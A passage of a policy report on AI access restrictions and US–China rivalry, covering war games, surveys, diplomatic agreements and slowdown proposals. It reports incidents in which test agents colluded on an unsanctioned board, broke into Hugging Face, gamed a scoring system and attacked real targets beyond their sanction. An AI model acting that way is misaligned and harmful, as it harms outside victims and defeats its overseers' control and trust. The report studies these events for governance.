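None of these tests would measure what the restriction itself achieved, which also depends on how many attackers would have used Fable 5 and how much work defenders lost. Staged access offers a way to find out if more qualified organisations apply than a programme such as Project Glasswing can admit. The developer could choose among them by lot, then compare how many flaws the admitted and excluded organisations repaired and how many break-ins they suffered. Because break-ins are rare, the comparison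 would need many organisations, and the excluded ones would still get some of the benefit through shared software.

### Danger from the developer's own use

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the result.

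Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A ban on foreign customers could not have prevented the break-in, because the prototype had no customers. Staged access would not have helped either. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

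OpenAI limited the investigation in ways a developer can when it alone controls a model. It asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although it let them return twice for more data. The investigators said they could not query the main model, according to reader comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, which made another incident less likely but also prevented outsiders from reproducing the behaviour under controlled conditions.

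AISI, a British government testing body, had a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to measure their full ability. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and that models from another developer caused the rest. AISI has since published an investigation into why Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5, attempted an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain.

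Despite these incidents, restricting access may have prevented other break-ins, since more organisations might otherwise have run equally capable agents with safeguards off. But the danger from a developer's own use depends on how well it isolates and monitors its systems, which rules about customers do not improve. Governments also have to protect their test facilities, particularly if they want many countries to check the same model.

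### What a classified threshold hides

Outsiders do not know how the National Security Agency chooses the tasks in its classified benchmark for covered models, how many attempts each model gets or how much computing power it may use. Published British tests indicate that these choices can change the result. When UK AISI measured the length of tasks that models could complete, it limited them to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text they process. Without the limit, the strongest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a length.

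If the threshold were success in half of all attempts at a simulated attack, the first version of Mythos Preview would fall below it and the newer version above it, although both had the same name. Officials could also misclassify a model by chance if they ran too few attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed in at least five of ten attempts 37% of the time, but in at least 50 of 100 attempts only about 3% of the time.

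Officials have good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, and some tasks might reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. But the agency could publish the number of attempts, the computing budget and the margin of error without revealing the tasks. It could also let an allied institute with security clearance repeat the tests. A government whose hospitals had lost access to a model could then find out whether the model scored clearly above the threshold or exceeded it by chance.

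## Games and surveys: how leaders and publics react to rivalry

Games and surveys can test whether people choose as the race models predict. In the games, officials and experts handle an imagined AI crisis, while in the surveys, members of the public weigh national advantage against safety.

### How a game about AI rivalry runs

In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments or companies, hear about a crisis and decide what to do. A moderator then tells them what happens. Intelligence Rising, a well-known example, typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, also helped build an online version, but he and his colleagues find the board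 game more instructive.

Facilitators who oversaw 43 of these games in four years noticed that races between teams were destabilising. They also saw players reach international agreements, which then often came under strain. These are impressions, not a count of outcomes, but they suggest that players try to bargain as well as race.

The outcome of a game can depend on the moderator's judgement. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

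The American team's decision is some evidence, though weak, of how people like its members behave. The higher risk of invasion came from the game's moderator, so it doesn't show how China would behave. Counting how often chip bans led to war in such games would largely measure what the designers already believed.

### American officials in an imagined crisis

The research organisation RAND runs the largest published series of such games. By October 2025 it had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Girven. That is about 13 people per two-hour session. The scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, or crises during its development.

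Players usually act as the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on security. They discuss a crisis, learn that it has changed, usually for the worse, and recommend a response. Note-takers record the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from several sessions.

The scenario closest to the race models opens with an intelligence report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players more worried about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

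Players who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even though the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures to carry it out. So hearing that a rival was moving fast was not enough to make everyone race. This fits the theoretical argument that a state's choice depends on whether it expects winning alone to be better than mutual restraint.

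In another RAND scenario, players had to respond without knowing who had attacked them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and they wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks, but they considered it very difficult to do both.

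The same deaths could lead to confrontation or cooperation, depending on whom officials blamed. Players asked for better ways to trace an attack quickly. Restrictions that cut off joint testing and warnings between rivals could make tracing harder, since some of the evidence about an escaped system might be in the other country.

The results are better evidence about Washington's policy community than about its leaders. Of the 50 people who played this scenario, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts. In one session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between the four sessions.

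### Whether to restrict the model

Two other exercises asked players more directly about restrictions. In the scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help whether or not a restriction worked.

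*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. In the scenario, the officials' own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The players' proposals included restricting access to the model. But acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and harming a company the state had invested in. Officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and depended on what the developer told them.

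The second turn introduced an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards, so the officials could no longer control the danger through their power over FlowGPT's developer. They also debated whether to share warnings with only a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

In these European sessions, the reluctance to restrict a model came from a government's stake in its own company, a motive that is easy to overlook when theorizing about rivalry between states. Britain or France could face the same problem if the national AI projects they are now funding produce a dangerous model.

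### Who plays the rival

In most of these exercises, nobody plays the rival, so they do not test how a rival would react to a restriction. In RAND's format, American or European players respond to events that the designers wrote in advance.

| Exercise | Sessions | Players | Who decided the rival's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (Paris) | 1 | 12 | Players, with a moderator judging the consequences |
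| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 per session | The script |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | The script |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | The script |
| European cyber exercises | 3 | 15–20 per session | The script |
| Red Kraken | 1 | Members of two House committees | An AI agent |

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game held on 21 July 2026. Members of Congress from both parties played as the United States against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In a simulated crisis over Taiwan, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. As the Americans adjusted their defences, it moved on to targets they had left exposed.

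The agent adapted to its opponents, which a script cannot do. But the rules let it choose only where to attack, so it could not offer a deal, and the operations it learned from exclude cases in which China decided not to attack. The exercise is useful for finding weak points in American logistics, but it cannot show whether Beijing would attack, bargain or do nothing.

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, organised a White House simulation of an AI arms race with China that covered trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* It may be the most relevant exercise, because the players worked for the government that would have had to make the decisions, but its results are secret. Officials could still learn more about one of the most dangerous choices, whether to intervene to stop China from developing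 AGI. In August the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might do so.

To learn whether restrictions make people race, researchers would have to run one scenario many times and have the rival impose a restriction in only half of the sessions. If 30% of groups raced without a restriction and 60% raced with one, researchers would need about 42 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 84 sessions for one question, whereas RAND had run 52 across nine scenarios. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as preparedness, and RAND does not claim to predict what governments will do.

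### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

Surveys can reach enough people for a proper experiment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an American survey of 2,000 adults, published in January 2019, that randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. The first article quoted a National Security Council official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

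Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it lost some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Their answers were almost unrelated (correlation of −0.05), so people who favored investing more in military AI were about as likely as others to favor cooperation.

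The articles had little effect on people's answers. The call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect on either answer. The warning that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the similar warning that quoted Hawking had no clear effect. The difference may be due to the speaker, the wording or chance. The experiment tested three articles on two questions, and if none of the articles had any effect and the six comparisons were independent, at least one would still appear significant about a quarter of the time.

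The experiment also could not measure the effect of calling AI a race, because all participants, including those who read no article, had just been told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A better test would tell one group about a race, another about a shared danger, and a third about neither. It would also ask about current policies, such as chip controls and limits on foreign access to models. Few Americans had used a capable chatbot in 2019, so their views may have been easier or harder to change than they are now.

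### What Chinese and other publics prefer

In a larger experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

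Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. The preference for international rules over national ones was only about a quarter as strong. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. In the two countries that matter most for a race, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

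Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that opinion follows a country's competitive position, as it does on trade and the environment. If they are right, a treaty would appeal least to the publics whose governments would have to give up the most. But the experiment did not mention a rival or ask about a particular treaty. Respondents also preferred international rules more strongly for military AI, so people may see more need for cooperation when the danger clearly crosses borders.

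Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.072). They may be more optimistic about AI. Lawfare cites a KPMG survey in 47 countries in which 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticise official policy.

### Wanting the lead and wanting limits

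American polls can seem to support opposite policies, depending on whether the question mentions a downside. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", and only 43% said "extremely" or "very" important.

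Support did not necessarily collapse in a year, because another 34% told Pew that leadership was "somewhat important", which brings the total to 77%. A politician could truthfully call American leadership a priority for a large majority or for a minority, depending on which answers they counted.

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters what they would give up for the lead in AI, which neither earlier question had asked. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats and independents.

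But in the company's March 2025 survey, majorities of voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development, as well as stricter rules at home. Voters might therefore accept both safety rules for American companies and chip controls on China.

Many Americans also do not believe the United States has a lead to protect. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while most measurements put Chinese models several months behind. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% compared with 30%), yet they are more supportive of regulation. This does not fit the idea that fear of falling behind makes people oppose rules, but the parties differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how individuals reason.

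### From answers to decisions

In both the games and the surveys, people who saw AI itself as dangerous were more willing to put safety first. This was true of the officials and analysts in RAND's scenario about a Chinese AGI programme and of the public in the seven-country experiment.

The games and surveys differ on how much people will risk to stay ahead. Most voters in the Change Research survey accepted the possible loss of the lead, while many of RAND's players wanted to speed up. This may be partly because the players had heard that China would reach AGI within a year, whereas the voters faced no deadline. Social position may matter too. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Senior officials mostly belong to that group, so a poll of the whole public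 may overstate how cautious officials are.

Players and poll respondents also do not live with the consequences of their answers. An official who recommends a chip ban in a two-hour game does not face an angry ally, a lawsuit or a company that has lost its customers. These pressures could make a real government more cautious than the players, but the embarrassment of changing its mind could also keep it on a dangerous course.

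Public opinion does not determine policy. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, to be the least consistent with what people, including Americans, want. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, but their government set up the World AI Cooperation Organization.

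## Diplomatic record: what states argue and what they have agreed

Governments that restrict AI usually argue that the restrictions also make the countries losing access safer, and those countries usually disagree. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had agreed to limit what it builds or withholds.

### The American argument

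Vice President JD Vance set out the American position at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from gaining capabilities "that threaten all of our people". On this view, keeping those capabilities from adversaries protects allies as well as Americans.

Advocates of American leadership assume that some country will have the strongest models. If that country is a democracy, its courts and journalists can expose a dangerous system or an abuse of power, which helps foreigners too. A long lead can also give developers time for precautions, as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

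Other countries have to take much of this on trust because the Trump administration has not published its framework for testing models and opposes international control. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This suggests that his administration is not using the American lead to be careful.

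### China's complaint and its own controls

Chinese officials argue that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold other countries back. The Ministry of Commerce made this accusation when the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' AI development.

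The June 2026 order supports the complaint. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, but he shut out almost all foreigners, including civilians from allied countries such as Canada. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also notes that Trump has openly called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race.

However, a restriction that is too broad can still address a real danger, since an army can use chips that a hospital bought. China also uses export controls. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and this also cut supplies to other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China also cites national security as a reason for its draft controls on AI technologies.

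China's alternative is a world body for AI, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The World AI Cooperation Organization followed a year later. It offers poorer countries help that Washington does not. But China, its host, is one of the two main competitors in AI, and members would still depend on Beijing to let Chinese companies release strong models. The organization may also be badly placed to restrain AI, because it was set up to spread it.

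### Countries without frontier models

The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, rejected technological monopolies in its September 2023 Havana declaration and argued that states that dominate information technology should not use it to contain other countries' development. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries had joined all of them.

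These countries complain mostly about inequality, but they also have a security argument. A bank in Nairobi faces the same attackers as a bank in New York. If only the American bank's suppliers can use the best model to find flaws, criminals may turn to the Nairobi bank because it is easier to attack. Kenya would then suffer some of the harm from a restriction it had no part in designing. Most poorer countries can't raise their objections at the G7, as France could, and have no equivalent of ASML's machines, which the Netherlands can bargain with.

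A restricting government can reply that each additional user might leak the model, and that lack of permission is often not the main obstacle to using it. Anyone may download Kimi K3, for example, but few small organisations own enough chips to run it. This is a fair reply to a demand for the model itself, but it does not explain why poorer countries should go without early warnings, finished patches and help installing them, which can all be provided without sharing the model.

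At the UN, the United States and China have both accepted the general aim of closing the gap between countries in AI. The General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution in March 2024 and a Chinese one that July, each calling for help to do this. Neither resolution is binding, and neither obliges a state to share a model or warn others about a flaw.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. Delegates can therefore discuss unequal access to AI there, but neither covers the military uses that the United States cites when it denies access.

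### The European position

The EU addresses dangerous AI mainly by regulating developers. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties depend on what a model can do, not on the nationality of its users.

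Europe can enforce this approach only through access to its market. This is a weakness because a developer that finds the rules too burdensome can withhold a model from Europeans, who spent the summer of 2026 asking for more access. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Europeans do not reject restriction in principle either. The Netherlands, citing security, has required export licences for some advanced chip-making machines since 2023. European officials objected in June mainly because Washington had treated allies like adversaries.

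Summits have exposed these differences. In November 2023 the United States, China and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on AI risks. In Paris 15 months later, around 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said it refused because the text did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security.

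### How the US–China dialogue resumed

Fudan University traces the official US-China dialogue on AI to November 2023, when the two countries' presidents agreed to it in San Francisco. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side seemed to see the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the Americans wanted to manage specific risks.

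Later in 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The AI dialogue did not resume until Trump and Xi agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Xiao wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition.

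Some former American officials make a more self-interested case for the talks, arguing that Washington can use them to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal less.

China and the United States first held the new dialogue in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been its main American spokesman. Including AI in the trade talks gives it a regular place on the agenda, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI discussions. The leaders extended their trade truce that month by only two months.

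### What they agreed in September and November

On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and maintained that both leaders had agreed to the term, while China's State Council called it AI.

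Neither government has defined an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that it is also unclear what each would tell the other, who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. RAND's players faced this problem when they could not tell a Chinese attack from an escaped AI system.

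Two events from the summer of 2026 show what the channel might miss. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the US government could not have learned of the attack from the company while it was under way. A hotline works only if companies detect incidents and have to report them. In June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Even if Washington had considered the incident serious, a channel to Beijing would not have warned Australia.

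On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. China's public summary did not list those subjects.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026). The reported remark was general and did not mention weapons. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

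Bessent's words allow two readings. He wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). On the narrower reading, an armed drone could still choose a target alone in a small operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves 500 targets in an eight-hour shift, with less than a minute for each. By late November neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

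| Agreement | What it promises | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | An exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits | Participants, agenda and any duty to act |
| Incident channel (September) | Communication about AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers and what follows |
| Human control of military AI (November, as described by Bessent) | Human involvement in military decisions | How much involvement, which actions are "major" and how to check |

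It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, and by early December neither appeared to have announced a separate session of officials. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had expected the summit to advance the dialogue.

The agreements also leave the restrictions in place. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders parted without resolving their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Brookings lists open-weight models, chip controls and China's access to American models among the issues the two sides still have to address.

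### Cooperation that gives little away

Officials who fear helping a rival can choose what to cooperate on. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers of joint safety research. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technologies such as power grids, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden weakness in shared tools.

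Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of work and judged verification methods and shared protocols to be the least risky. Verification checks a claim that someone has already made, such as a developer's claim to have trained a model on a particular set of data. Evaluating a model is riskier because it might uncover a new ability, which could help a rival or reveal how to build a weapon. Shared infrastructure is also riskier, because computers provided for safety research can be used to train dangerous models too.

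States can limit what an inspector learns by agreeing beforehand on which instruments the inspector may use. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Similar rules could let an inspector measure a data centre's computing power without examining its security systems. A state might still hide a back door in a jointly built instrument to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find their flaws.

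Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. They could cover the security of model weights, the contents of a safety plan or the definition of an AI incident. A shared definition of an incident would fill the main gap in the September agreement without requiring either country to show the other a model. States can still compete to shape a standard in favour of their own companies.

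By this reasoning, some parts of Bessent's agenda are safer than others. Agreeing on how to run and report a hacking test reveals much less than exchanging the test's tasks.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Methods for controlling AI are suitable for sharing in this way only if they don't also make models more capable, and many of them do.

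Bucknall and colleagues compared risks but did not measure benefits. Two governments could hold harmless meetings on standards for years without becoming safer. Verification is probably more useful, because any agreement to limit AI would need it.

### Proposals to slow development

Most of the restrictions of 2026 limited who could use a model. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for limits on development. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building stronger AI.

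In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, admit outside testers and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

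At the end of the month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer could pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct next word a probability *p*, its perplexity over a text is

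exp(−average of ln *p*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives every correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers could also avoid a limit on perplexity by relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions.

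David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes rules that an industry has shaped to suit itself. Large companies can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than start-ups can, and newcomers would have to meet standards that their established competitors had helped write. Customers of four AI companies have also sued, alleging that the companies' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

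The charge applies more to some parts of these plans than to others. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier developers, and the wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model. OpenAI's limits would also restrict the leading company first and let others catch up. Both companies could still gain if they chose the tests and thresholds, so an independent regulator with published criteria would be a better safeguard than their assurances.

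### Slowing down when a rival does not

A government can sometimes justify slowing its own companies on national security grounds even if a rival refuses to join. The slowdown has to reduce the danger from the country's own AI by more than it increases the danger from the rival.

Suppose a state is certain to stay ahead if it keeps racing, but racing carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that harms every country. Slowing down reduces that chance to 7% if the state stays ahead, but gives its rival a 10% chance of taking the lead. If the rival's AI would then have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk falls to 8.3% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 20%). If a more careless rival's chance is 40%, the overall risk rises to 10.3%. Slowing down makes the world safer only if the rival's chance is below 37%.

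A state that slows down also fears that its rival will win without a catastrophe. If it considers that outcome half as bad as a catastrophe, slowing down alone raises its expected loss from 10 to 12.3, on a scale where a certain catastrophe is 100. It would therefore keep racing, although a country that does not mind who wins would want it to slow down. If the rival also slowed down and the order of the race stayed the same, the risk of catastrophe would be 7% for everyone. These numbers are invented, but they show how national and global security can conflict even when a government estimates every risk correctly.

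How long a state could slow down alone depends on its lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average. If Chinese developers kept their pace and American developers waited 90 days before each new generation, the lead would run out during the third wait, or during the fourth if each wait were 60 days. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models.

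### What inspectors would have to check

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. To verify an agreement between rivals, inspectors would first need to know how many advanced chips each side has and where they are, and then how much of that computing power goes into training. Bucknall and colleagues say methods for checking this are at an early stage. Any devices used would also have to resist physical tampering.

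Amodei's waiting period would be harder to verify. Inspectors would have to know when a company had finished a model and whether its staff were using it to build the next one, and satellite images cannot show either. Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly, because if they took four months to discover that a company had ignored a 90-day wait, the company would already have gained everything it could from cheating.

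Evaluators inside each company could notice sooner, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's officials into its leading laboratories. They might more readily accept inspectors from a third country, or instruments that report only a measurement agreed on beforehand.

The export controls have also made chips harder to count, because smugglers have brought an unknown number into China. To give an honest inventory, China would have to declare chips whose purchase broke American law, and the United States would have to decide whether to punish the sellers or accept the inventory.
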